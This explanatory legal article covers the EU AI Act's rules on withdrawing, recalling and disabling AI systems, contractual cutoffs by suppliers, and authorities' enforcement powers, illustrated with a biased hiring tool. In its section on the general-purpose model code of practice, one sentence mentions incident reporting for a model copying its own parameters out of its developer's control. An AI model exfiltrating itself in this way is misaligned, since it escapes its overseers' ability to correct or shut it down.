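# Statutory duties to withdraw or disable AI systems and contractual rights to cut off access

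## What do withdrawal, recall, disabling and termination mean for an AI system?

An AI system can go out of use because the law requires it or because its supplier stops providing it. In the European Union the law is mainly the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Lawmakers amended it in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the Act a company may have to withdraw, disable or recall a system, and a public authority may order it to do so. A supplier's terms of service, which are its contract with customers, also allow it to suspend a customer temporarily or end the relationship permanently. Either act is a cutoff. The results can look the same to the customer, whose software stops working and returns an error, but they are different acts in law, since the Act's measures apply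 to the system and a cutoff applies to a customer.

For example, a small company, the tool provider, might sell employers a subscription to a tool that ranks job applicants. The company has no language model of its own, so its software sends the text of each CV, with instructions, to a large model that belongs to another company, the model supplier, and turns the reply into a score. The model runs on the supplier's computers or those of a cloud partner, and the tool provider reaches it through an API, a channel by which one program sends requests to another. Employers use the scores to decide whom to interview, and the applicants have probably never heard of either company.

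*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines the roles of most of these parties. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name, so the tool provider is the provider of the hiring tool. The model supplier is also a provider, but of a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task and which others can build into their own products. The employer is a deployer because it uses the tool under its own authority and for professional purposes. The term "operator" covers providers, deployers, importers, distributors and a few others. The applicant is not an operator, but she falls within the Act's scope as an affected person located in the Union, under Article 2 as printed in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). She is a party to neither contract.

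A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act's rules on AI systems, supervises the hiring tool and the employer. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the model. If the model supplier released its own hiring tool, the AI Office would normally supervise that tool too, while an unrelated employer would stay under its national authority. National arrangements were still incomplete in the summer of 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* listed only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania as having notified the Commission of a designated contact point, and three more countries were awaiting a final national decision.

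Annex III of the Act lists hiring, and a system with a listed use is generally high-risk. Annex I also makes some systems high-risk, namely AI tied to regulated products such as medical devices. Angene (2026) notes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a decision, even when a person makes that decision.

Roles can also change. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), from Data Protection Report, points out that an employer that sets up a general chatbot to screen CVs, instead of using a hiring tool, may itself become a provider, with much heavier duties. The chatbot's supplier may also be unable to avoid the high-risk rules by forbidding hiring uses in its contractual usage policy. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the system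 still counts as high-risk if the supplier's sales pages show it ranking CVs. The draft is not binding, and the Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

### Stopping supply and stopping use

Article 3(17) of the EU AI Act defines withdrawal as any measure meant "to prevent an AI system in the supply chain being made available" on the market. Making a system available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. Recall, defined in Article 3(16), applies to systems that deployers already have, and covers any measure meant to return them to the provider, take them out of service or disable their use.

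Suppose forty employers have the hiring tool when its provider discovers that it marks down people with gaps in their careers. If the provider withdraws the tool, no other employer can buy it and any reseller has to stop offering it, but the forty employers go on using it to rank people. If the provider recalls the tool, they have to stop as well. Both definitions depend on the aim of a measure, so on the wording a provider that instructs all forty employers to stop has carried out a recall measure even if three of them ignore the message.

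Article 20 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system that breaks the rules to bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. Yet Article 3(16) already treats disabling as a form of recall, and Article 3 does not define it separately. One guess is that the drafters listed it separately to cover cases such as a company that builds a hiring tool and uses it only on its own applicants. That company has not supplied the tool to anyone, so it has nothing to recall, but it can still switch the tool off. The distinction matters little for a provider with customers, since Article 20 allows whichever measure is appropriate.

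The overlap between recall and disabling matters more where a list of powers omits disabling. In serious cases the AI Office can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. That list doesn't include disabling, so the Office would presumably have to use recall to get a model switched off. Even that requires a little interpretation, because Article 3 defines recall and withdrawal only for AI systems, and the Act distinguishes models from systems.

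### Words made for products

The vocabulary comes from product-safety law. When a kettle has a faulty switch, the manufacturer stops deliveries to shops (withdrawal) and asks buyers to return their kettles (recall). The AI Act also uses that law's other concepts, including importers, distributors, harmonised standards, and the CE marking by which a provider declares that its system meets the rules. Article 3 defines a market surveillance authority by reference to Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general EU law on policing the product market. In recital 33 of the European Union's Omnibus, lawmakers gave the AI Office the powers that such authorities hold under that regulation.

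Unlike a kettle, a hosted hiring tool stays with its provider. The employer has a login but no copy, so there is nothing to return. The provider carries out both withdrawal and recall by controlling access. It refuses new accounts to withdraw the tool, and also closes existing ones to recall it. Cutting off an employer who already has access is therefore probably a matter for recall. One could argue that each day's service to an existing subscriber is a new supply "for use", so that withdrawal alone would cut off everyone. But that reading would make recall almost redundant for hosted systems, and it is hard to reconcile with a definition of recall that expressly covers disabling.

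The supplier of a hosted model can end its use from its own side, but a recall is harder when the customer holds a copy. If the tool provider builds on a model with open weights, anyone can download the model's parameters and run it without the developer's help. The developer can take down the download page and ask people who have the files to stop using them, but it cannot disable the copies on their servers. A recall then works only if each holder cooperates or an authority deals with the holders one by one.

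Lawmakers took this difference into account in recital 12 of the Omnibus, which concerns the new ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent. They suggest that providers who keep effective control of a system, for instance through a platform or web interface, could monitor and report misuse. A provider must correct a bypassed safeguard as far as is reasonable given how it released the system, including when the release is open-source. The recital concerns only this ban and the related one on child sexual abuse material, so it does not set a general rule on recall, but the same practical limit applies to any downloaded copy. An open licence does not by itself exempt a hiring tool from the Act, because the exemption for free and open-source systems in Article 2(12) does not cover systems placed on the market as high-risk.

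### Acting on an account

The contractual acts have no statutory definitions, and each supplier writes its own. Generally, a supplier that suspends an account stops answering the customer's requests but may start again. Terminating the agreement ends the customer's right to use the service. A supplier can also retire a model version, which means it stops running that version for all customers, regardless of their conduct.

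Suspension and termination apply to a customer's access, while the statutory measures apply to a system or a model. In the example of the forty employers, if an authority orders the hiring tool off the market, the order applies to the tool itself, so the tool provider can't avoid it by opening a new account with its model supplier. If the model supplier instead terminates the tool provider's account, all forty employers may lose the tool within a minute, but the tool's legal status doesn't change. The old contract doesn't stop the tool provider from connecting the tool to a competitor's model and selling it again the next week. The supplier's other customers also keep their access to the model, and they may include another company with an equally bad hiring tool.

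A supplier might close an account over unpaid bills when nothing is wrong with the tool, so a cutoff is not evidence that a system is dangerous. The tool provider can also close one employer's account for misuse and leave the other thirty-nine open, whereas a recall over a fault in the tool could hardly be that selective.

Retirement fits the division less neatly. It is a commercial decision that the contract permits, but it applies to the model, and in practice it has much the same effect as withdrawal and recall combined. Article 3(17) sets no condition about motive or who takes the measure. On a literal reading, a company that drops an old AI system from its catalogue for business reasons has therefore withdrawn it, even without any finding that the system was faulty.

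The Act presupposes these contracts. A company in the tool provider's position is a "downstream provider", meaning one that integrates a model into a system, and the definition includes cases where another entity supplies the model "based on contractual relations".

### What applies on 5 December 2026

The definitions have applied since February 2025, but many of the duties that use them do not apply yet. Most of the dates below come from Article 113 of the Act, as the Omnibus amended it, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities is in Article 111(2), and the 2027 deadline for older general-purpose models comes from WSGR Data Advisor. The date for the AI Office's supervision of certain systems comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive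 competence*.

| Rule | Date | Applies on 5 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of withdrawal and recall (Article 3); original list of banned practices (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models marketed on or after 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | Yes |
| Authorities' procedure for systems presenting a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights (Article 79) | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
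| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, including restriction, withdrawal and recall | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| AI Office's exclusive supervision of certain AI systems (Article 75) | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Deadline for providers of general-purpose models marketed before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | No |
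| Corrective duties of providers (Article 20) and duties of deployers (Article 26), Annex III systems such as hiring tools | 2 December 2027 | No |
| The same duties, Annex I systems | 2 August 2028 | No |
| Deadline for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | No |

On 5 December 2026, an authority will already have a procedure under the Act for dealing with a dangerous AI system, but a tool provider that finds a fault in its hiring tool will not yet have a duty under Article 20 to withdraw or disable it. Article 6, which classifies the tool as high-risk, does not apply to it until December 2027. A model supplier, however, can enforce its contract terms against the tool provider from the day they take effect.

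Article 20 may apply less fully to products. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people at least as well as the Act does, and in those areas it may limit a range of duties, including those in Article 20. AI in machinery no longer falls under the Act's main regime. The Commission is to write the Act's requirements into machinery law instead, but Article 20 is not among the provisions it must carry over, so a machine builder's duty to withdraw or recall a faulty product will have to come from machinery law itself.

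### Systems already on the market

For high-risk systems that are on the market or in service before the high-risk rules start, Article 111(2) applies the Act to operators only if the design changes significantly after that date. The cutoff was originally 2 August 2026. The Omnibus ties it to the new start dates, which for a hiring tool means 2 December 2027, so a tool that reaches its first customer in November 2027 still falls under Article 111(2).

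According to recital 39, it is enough that one unit of the same "type and model" was lawfully on the market in time. ("Model" here means a product model, as with cars, not an AI model.) The provider may then keep selling further units without new obligations or certification as long as the design stays the same. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) shares this reading. Tools intended for public authorities lose the protection on 2 August 2030. Article 111(2) contains no end date for other tools, so a tool for private employers might never have to comply if its design never changes.

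It is less clear how far the protection extends. Under the article, none of the Regulation applies to these operators except the prohibitions in Article 5. The recital describes a narrower exemption, from the requirements and certification for high-risk systems. The provider of an old, unchanged hiring tool could argue from the article's wording that Article 79 does not apply to it either. An authority could reasonably cite the recital in reply, but a recital cannot override the article it explains.

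Hosted software also fits the rule awkwardly. It has no units as kettles do, although a subscription is a natural equivalent, and its makers update it constantly. The tool provider may not control the biggest change. If the model supplier retires the version the hiring tool uses in 2028, the tool provider has to switch to another, and applicants may get different scores. Article 111(2) doesn't settle whether the switch is a significant change of design, but it plausibly is. If so, the model supplier's decision would end the grace period and bring the hiring tool under Article 20.

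## When must a provider or deployer stop a system without being ordered to?

Article 20 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to deal with a fault without waiting for an authority to ask. This duty starts on 2 December 2027 for hiring tools. Employers that use these tools, and companies that import or resell them, have separate duties, some of which are stricter. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have no equivalent of Article 20, but they can commit to withdrawal and recall by signing a voluntary code.

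### What starts the provider's duty

Article 20(1) applies to the provider of a system already on the market or in service. In the hiring example, this is the tool provider, even when the fault lies in the language model it rents. The model supplier has no duty under Article 20 for a tool it does not provide. However, Article 25(4), as Osborne Clarke prints it, requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the tool provider needs in order to comply.

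The duty can pass to another company. If a reseller puts its own name on the tool, or an employer substantially modifies it, that company becomes the provider under Article 25 in place of the original one. The original provider must generally still share what it knows about the tool's limitations and failure modes, but the company responsible for stopping the tool may understand it less well than the company that built it.

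The duty begins when providers "consider or have reason to consider" that the system does not conform to the Regulation. "Reason to consider" extends the duty to a provider that has evidence of non-conformity but has not drawn that conclusion, or does not want to. The Act does not define the phrase or set a probability threshold for it.

Suppose a rejected applicant writes to the tool provider that her career break must have counted against her. Her email is probably a reason to investigate, but not yet a reason to consider the tool non-compliant. The engineers then run 500 CVs through the tool twice, with and without a two-year gap, and the gap lowers the score almost every time. They also find that nobody checked the training data for this kind of bias, which the Act requires. The provider now has reason to consider the tool non-compliant, whatever its managers believe.

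Cases in between are harder. The phrase "reason to consider" in Article 20 of the EU AI Act seems to require somewhat more than a suspicion. The Commission's summary of the article, printed above the official text, refers to providers that "suspect or confirm" non-compliance, which would set a lower threshold, but the summary has no legal force.

A provider's duty to act under Article 20(1) depends on whether its system conforms with the Regulation, and it can arise even if nobody has been harmed. Articles 9 to 15 impose requirements on such matters as risk management, data, documentation, logging and human oversight. A tool that ranks every applicant fairly but keeps no logs fails the logging requirement, so its provider must act. A system that meets every requirement can still hurt someone, because the requirements reduce risk without removing it. Harm alone therefore does not trigger Article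 20(1), although it is often good evidence that a system does not conform.

### Repair or stop

Once the duty begins, the provider must "immediately" take the necessary corrective action, though the article doesn't specify a number of days. Retraining a model can take weeks, and a provider that starts on the first day can argue that it acted immediately. But if the tool keeps marking down applicants during those weeks, the provider would struggle to argue that retraining was all that was necessary.

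Article 20 lets the provider choose among repair, withdrawal, disabling and recall "as appropriate", which leaves it a good deal of discretion. The article doesn't specify any class of fault for which the provider must stop the system, and it doesn't require the provider to give written reasons or have an outsider review the choice. The provider also has a financial reason to prefer a software patch to a recall, since a patch usually doesn't interrupt subscription income.

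Still, "as appropriate" requires the provider to choose an action that is sufficient for the fault, and an authority that disagrees with the choice can order a stronger measure or seek a fine. If the only fault is an incomplete technical file, completing the file should be enough. If the fault affects one feature, such as a score for "career consistency", the provider could switch that feature off and leave the rest running.

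Withdrawal alone will seldom be enough for a tool that already has customers, because the provider would still have to repair or recall it.

Repair can also take longer than expected because a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that was not planned in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Replacing the underlying language model might well qualify, but returning to an earlier version that had already passed probably would not. For a hosted tool, the quickest lawful course may be to disable the tool, or the faulty feature, while repairing it.

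### When the fault endangers people

Article 20(2) adds duties when the provider "becomes aware" that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights in the sense of Article 79(1). The provider must immediately investigate the causes, with the deployer that reported the problem if there was one. It must also inform the competent market surveillance authority and any notified body (an independent certifier) that issued a certificate for the system.

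"Becomes aware" seems to require actual knowledge, a higher threshold than "reason to consider". A provider could therefore have to correct its tool before it has to notify the authority. For a fault that creates no such risk, like the missing logs, Article 20 does not require a report to the authority. The provider has to inform its distributors and deployers of the corrective action, but it does not have to make the fault public.

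A system can conform to every requirement and still present a risk. Article 20(2) requires the provider to report "the nature of the non-compliance", so the drafters seem to have assumed that a risk always comes with a breach. If there is no breach, the provider must, on the wording, investigate and report, but Article 20(1) does not oblige it to withdraw or recall the system. An authority can still intervene. Article 73(6) also closes part of the gap, because it requires corrective action after a serious incident whether or not the system complied.

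Under the same provision, the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who starts changing the model to see what went wrong could breach this rule. Blocking access normally leaves the evidence intact, which is another reason to disable the system first after a serious incident and repair it afterwards.

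### Deployers, importers and distributors

Deployers, importers and distributors have narrower duties than providers, which differ in how much the company must know and in what it must then do. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 23* and *Article 24* set out those of importers and distributors.

| Operator and provision | What it must know or have reason to consider | What it must do |
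|---|---|---|
| Provider, Article 20(1) | Reason to consider that the system breaches the Act | Immediately repair, withdraw, disable or recall |
| Provider, Article 20(2) | Awareness that the system presents a risk | Immediately investigate and inform the authority |
| Deployer, Article 26(5) | Reason to consider that use according to the instructions may result in a risk | Inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use |
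| Importer, Article 23(2) | Sufficient reason to consider that the system breaches the Act or is falsified | Not place it on the market until it conforms |
| Distributor before supply, Article 24(2) | Reason to consider, from information it has, that the system fails the technical requirements | Not supply it until it conforms |
| Distributor after supply, Article 24(4) | The same | Correct, withdraw or recall it, or ensure that another operator does |

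An employer must suspend use of the system if ordinary use *may* lead to a risk. Article 26(5) does not qualify this duty with "as appropriate", so the employer cannot continue ranking applicants while the provider works on a patch. It does not have to suspend use over a breach that endangers nobody, such as a defect in the provider's technical file.

The employer's duty to suspend use under Article 26(5) covers risks that arise when it follows the instructions. If the instructions require recruiters to review every rejection and a recruiter lets the tool reject people automatically, the danger may come from the misuse. Article 26(5) then might not require a suspension, but the employer would breach its duty under Article 26(1) to follow the instructions and would have to change its practice. Article 26(5) does not specify when a suspension ends. Presumably the employer may resume use once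 it no longer has reason to expect a risk, and Article 26(5) does not require it to wait for the authority's consent.

Article 26(8) places a further duty on public authorities. If a public authority finds that a high-risk system it plans to use is not registered in the EU database as required, it must not use the system and must inform the provider or distributor. The missing registration triggers this duty without any assessment of risk.

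An importer has no duty under Article 23 to withdraw or recall a system it has already sold. It must hold back a system it has not yet placed on the market, notify the provider and the authorities of a risk, and cooperate with the authorities. The provider and, within limits, the distributor must correct systems already sold. A distributor can meet its duty by ensuring that the provider acts. This is often the only realistic option for a reseller of hosted subscriptions, which may be unable to switch the tool off.

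A hosted tool may have no importer. If an American company sells subscriptions directly to employers in France, nobody in the Union is placing its product on the market. But Article 22(1) requires the company to have an authorised representative in the Union before it makes the tool available there. Under Article 22(4), the representative must end its mandate if it has reason to consider that the company is breaching its obligations, and must immediately tell the authority that it has done so and why. This does not switch off the tool, but it leaves the company without the required representative.

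### How the knowledge arises

A provider cannot safely avoid Article 20 by choosing not to look for faults, because Article 72, in the text from Osborne Clarke, requires it to run a post-market monitoring system. This system collects and studies data about how the tool performs after sale. The monitoring must be active and systematic, continue for the tool's whole lifetime and allow the provider to check whether the tool still complies. Where relevant, it must also cover the tool's interaction with other AI systems. Under Article 3(25), its purpose is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

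Article 11 requires technical documentation, which includes the monitoring plan. A provider without a plan therefore has incomplete documentation and, most likely, a non-conforming system, so the lack of a plan would itself be a reason to act. The Commission must publish guidance on the plan, with a template, by 2 September 2027. Before the Omnibus, it had to adopt a binding template by February 2026.

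Monitoring depends heavily on customers. The provider can see the CVs and scores it processes, but usually not whether the people the tool ranked low would have done the job well. The employer knows more about the people it hired but little about those it turned away. Article 26(5) requires employers to monitor the tool and, where relevant, inform the provider. An employer with sixty applicants a year may never notice a bias that is obvious across forty employers, so the provider has a better chance of detecting it if it combines the employers' data.

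Serious incidents follow a stricter timetable. Article 3(49) defines them as malfunctions or incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition also covers breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so discriminatory rejections by a hiring tool could count even though nobody is physically hurt.

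The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The normal limit is 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Reports normally go to the authority of the country where the incident occurred, but reports on systems that the AI Office supervises go to the Office.

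The provider's reporting period can begin when the deployer becomes aware of a serious incident, so a deployer that is slow to tell the provider can use up most of that time. Article 26(5) reduces this risk by requiring a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the reporting rules of Article 73 apply to the deployer instead.

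After reporting an incident, a provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk of the incident and take corrective action under Article 73(6). Osborne Clarke's text of Article 73 does not require the provider to switch the tool off on the day it reports. But a company that has told an authority that its tool probably caused unlawful discrimination will find it hard to argue later that it had no reason to consider the tool non-compliant.

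### General-purpose models

Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. According to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), it requires providers to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; monitor, report and address serious incidents; and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

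None of these duties expressly requires a provider to withdraw or recall a model. The closest, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, is the duty to report serious incidents and "possible corrective measures to address them". A provider could argue that it only has to describe such measures, but it must also mitigate the systemic risk. If no safeguard works, taking the model off the market may be the only mitigation left, in which case the general duty to mitigate would require it.

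The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a provider can show that it complies with Article 55. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, market or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, the signatory must keep the model off the market, restrict it, or "withdraw, or recall the model, as necessary". The measure does not mention disabling. The signatory must also add safeguards and repeat the risk assessment before it proceeds.

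The duty also arises when the signatory can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. It covers the signatory's own development and use of the model as well, whereas Article 20 applies only to systems already on the market or in service. One example of a restriction is changing licences or usage restrictions, so a signatory could carry out a safety commitment made under the Act by rewriting its terms of service.

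The signatory itself decides what counts as unacceptable. Under Measure 4.1, it must define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level the model has not reached, and justify the limits it chooses. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests may not reveal a model's full abilities and users may bypass its safeguards. For example, a company might set in advance the point at which a model's help with designing a pathogen becomes unacceptable. If a test puts the model just below that point, the company should already hold back because of the margin.

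Under Article 20, the tool provider chooses a remedy after it finds a fault, while the signatory has most of its discretion earlier, when it writes the criteria. The signatory must send those criteria to the AI Office and, before release, describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the company can't easily claim that it never considered it important.

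Signatories continue monitoring a model after release, collecting evidence from sources such as user feedback, outside researchers and breaches of their usage restrictions. They must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one. If a serious incident or near miss materially undermines the safety case, Samwald and colleagues require an updated report and a new assessment, which may lead to withdrawal or recall.

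Signatories must make an initial report to the AI Office within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own parameters out of the company's control. The decision to withdraw has no such deadline. Updates to the safety report only have to be ready within a "reasonable amount of time", a looser standard than "immediately" in Article 20.

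Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says non-signatories must demonstrate compliance by other means. A signatory that ignores Measure 4.2 breaks a voluntary commitment. This does not automatically breach Article 55, but the signatory loses much of its evidence of compliance. Even following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time, but that its benefits would depend on wide adoption.

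### Before the high-risk duties apply

The rules on monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) may already be in force but not yet apply to any system. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and the delay for high-risk systems covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so that wording does not delay them. However, they concern only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies a hiring tool as high-risk is delayed. The most natural reading is that a hiring tool's provider has no monitoring duty under Article 72 until December 2027.

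Article 5 of the EU AI Act already bans both the sale and the use of prohibited systems. A company that discovers its software infers employees' emotions at work, for no medical or safety reason, must therefore stop using it without waiting for an order.

For consumer products, the main substitute is the General Product Safety Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/988, which has applied since 13 December 2024. Article 2(9) of the AI Act leaves product-safety law untouched. More specific EU safety rules take priority over the general regulation where they cover the same risk.

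Under Article 9(8) of the General Product Safety Regulation, a manufacturer that has reason to believe, from the information it has, that its product is dangerous must immediately take corrective measures, including withdrawal or recall where appropriate. It must also inform consumers and the market surveillance authorities. This duty could apply to the manufacturer of a home-exercise device whose AI coach urges people past a safe heart rate. It is similar in structure to the duty in Article 20 of the AI Act, but it is triggered by danger, so an incomplete technical file would not be enough.

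This regulation also gives the user more than Article 20 of the AI Act, which provides no refund or replacement for the employer that loses its hiring tool. Under Article 36, a written recall notice must carry the heading "Product safety recall", describe the hazard and tell people to stop using the product immediately. It may not play down the danger with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary". Article 37 requires the company responsible to offer a free and timely remedy. Normally the consumer can choose between at least two of repair, replacement and a refund, but the company may offer only one if the others are impossible or disproportionately expensive.

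The regulation's reach over software with no device attached is less certain. It defines a product as an "item" that is intended for consumers or that they are likely to use, without mentioning software. An AI coach inside an exercise device is clearly part of a product, but the maker of a coaching website could at least argue that the website is not one.

The General Product Safety Regulation does not cover the hiring tool, because employers use the tool in their business and the harm it does is unfair rejection, not a danger to consumers' health or safety. Data protection and equality law still apply to how employers select people, and an employer that knowingly keeps using a biased tool risks claims from applicants. But if the tool provider discovers the career-gap fault on 5 December 2026, neither Article 20 nor the General Product Safety Regulation obliges it to recall the tool.

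## When can an authority order a system or model off the market?

A market surveillance authority can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system after evaluating the system and finding that it breaks the AI Act. If the company does not act in time, the authority can take the system off its national market. *Article 79* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out this procedure for systems that present a risk, and Articles 80, 82 and 83 adapt it to other cases. The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, with quite different tests for using them.

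### From suspicion to order

Article 79(1) borrows its definition of risk from product-safety law. Under Article 3(19) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), a product presents a risk if it could harm health, safety or another protected interest more than is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose or foreseeable use. For AI systems, the protected interests are health, safety and fundamental rights. A system can present a risk before it has harmed anyone, but the authority has to decide how much harm is acceptable. That is harder for a hiring tool than for a kettle because human recruiters also misjudge applicants.

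If the authority has "sufficient reason to consider" that a system presents such a risk, it must evaluate the system. The Act doesn't define this phrase or the "reason to consider" that starts a provider's duty under Article 20. The word "sufficient" suggests that the authority needs somewhat more evidence than the provider does, even though the authority only has to investigate at this stage. One angry email from a rejected applicant would probably not be enough, but thirty similar complaints from people with career breaks, passed on by an equality body, probably would be.

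During the evaluation, the authority checks whether the system meets all the Act's requirements and obligations, including those unrelated to the suspected risk. It must pay particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups. If it identifies a risk to fundamental rights, it must inform the national bodies that protect those rights and cooperate with them. The tool provider and the employers must also cooperate. The article, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets no deadline for finishing the evaluation.

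An authority starts the procedure when it suspects a risk, but it can issue an order under Article 79(2) only if it finds a breach. Suppose it suspects that the hiring tool marks down people with career gaps, and it finds no such bias but discovers that the tool keeps no logs. It must still require the provider to correct the lack of logs. If the tool is dangerous but breaks no rule, the authority has to use Article 82 instead.

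After finding a breach, the authority must without undue delay require the operator to bring the system into compliance, withdraw it or recall it. The authority may set the period, up to 15 working days or any shorter limit in the relevant product legislation. If it issues the order on Wednesday 1 March 2028, the tool provider has until 22 March at the latest, assuming no public holidays, which is little time to retrain a model and repeat its conformity assessment.

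The operator must correct every affected system that it has made available in the Union. An order from the Irish authority therefore requires the tool provider to correct the tool for its Polish customers too.

### When the operator does not comply

If the operator has not taken adequate action by the end of the period, the authority must take provisional measures. It can ban or restrict further supply of the system, withdraw it or recall it, but only on its national market. It must then notify the Commission and the other member states and describe the alleged breach, the risk and the operator's arguments.

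The notification must also indicate whether the breach results from a banned practice, a failure to meet the requirements for high-risk systems or the transparency duties in Article 50, or a shortcoming in an official technical standard. A provider that followed such a standard in good faith may still lose access to the market because the standard was inadequate.

Other national authorities and the Commission have three months from receipt of the notification to object, or 30 days if the case involves a practice banned by Article 5. If nobody objects, the measure is considered justified, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and authorities in the other countries must ensure that appropriate restrictions apply there without undue delay. If there is an objection, the dispute goes to the Commission.

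The national measure takes effect before this period ends. If the Irish authority recalls the hiring tool on 23 March and the others receive its notification on 27 March, Irish employers lose the tool in March, but the measure counts as justified across the Union only from late June. A Polish employer might keep using the tool for those three months if the provider ignores its Union-wide duty. The Polish authority could act sooner, though. Under Article 11(9) of the European Union's 2019 regulation, it must presume a product non-compliant if another country's authority has decided so, unless an authority outside that country has investigated and concluded otherwise.

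### Misclassified, compliant and undocumented systems

Under Article 6(3), a provider can classify a system with a use listed in Annex III as not high-risk if the system meets certain conditions and poses no significant risk of harm. The tool provider might claim, for example, that its software only puts CVs into a common format. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80* covers providers that misclassify their systems. The authority evaluates the classification if it has sufficient reason to consider the system high-risk, even if it doesn't suspect any danger.

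If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it must require the provider to comply with the Act and take appropriate corrective action within a period it may set. Article 80 does not limit this period to 15 working days, presumably because a provider that has never treated its system as high-risk may have to start documentation, testing and certification from scratch. A provider that misses the deadline faces a fine, and the authority then uses the same national measures and objection procedure as under Article 79. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules faces a fine even if it complies later.

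Article 80 covers only systems that a provider has classified as non-high-risk under Article 6(3). If the provider instead argues that its software is not a hiring tool, Article 80 does not squarely apply, so the authority would have to rely on Article 79 or its general powers.

*Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk* (Springlex, 2024) covers high-risk systems that meet every requirement but are still dangerous. Suppose the hiring tool passes all its tests, but every large employer in a region uses it, so it rejects the same people everywhere they apply. The authority could decide that this threatens their fundamental rights, even though no rule forbids it. It must first evaluate the tool under Article 79 and consult the national body that protects the rights concerned.

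Under Article 82, the authority then requires the operator to take appropriate measures so that the system no longer presents the risk. The article requires "corrective action" for all affected systems in the Union. It does not mention withdrawal or recall, but withdrawal may be the only action that works. The authority can also act to protect "other aspects of public interest", a wider category than the risks in Article 79(1). The Commission always reviews the national measure and decides whether it is justified, whereas under Article 79 a measure stands if neither the Commission nor another country objects.

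An authority can also act against a high-risk system for formal defects alone, without showing that anyone is at risk. The European Commission's *Article 83* lists these defects: a missing or improper CE marking, a missing or incorrect declaration of conformity, no registration in the EU database, no authorised representative where the Act requires one, and unavailable technical documentation. The authority first gives the provider a period to correct the defect. If the defect persists, the authority must restrict or prohibit supply of the system, or ensure its withdrawal or recall. The measure must be proportionate, so a mistake in a declaration would rarely justify a recall, but a refusal to produce any technical documentation could well lead to one.

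### The powers behind an order

The powers to examine a hosted tool and to act when a foreign provider ignores the authority come from Regulation 2019/1020, which applies to all AI systems and operators under the AI Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 74*. Article 79 does not set out these powers.

Article 14 of the European Union's regulation requires each country to give its authorities a minimum set of powers, which include demanding technical documents and access to embedded software, inspecting premises without notice, and acquiring samples under a false identity and reverse-engineering them. For the hiring tool, an inspector could open an account as an invented employer and submit pairs of CVs that differ only in a career gap. A country may let its authority use these powers directly or require it to apply to a court first, so the same order can take longer in one country than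 in another. The authority must act in proportion to the harm.

The corrective actions an authority can require under Article 16 include repair, withdrawal, recall, and destroying a product or "otherwise rendering it inoperable". The power to make a product inoperable is useful for hosted software because the regulation defines recall only as the return of a product, whereas the AI Act's definition also covers disabling it. The authority can require warnings or set conditions for sale only if the risk arises in certain conditions or for certain users. It might do so for a tool that works well on experienced applicants but poorly on school leavers.

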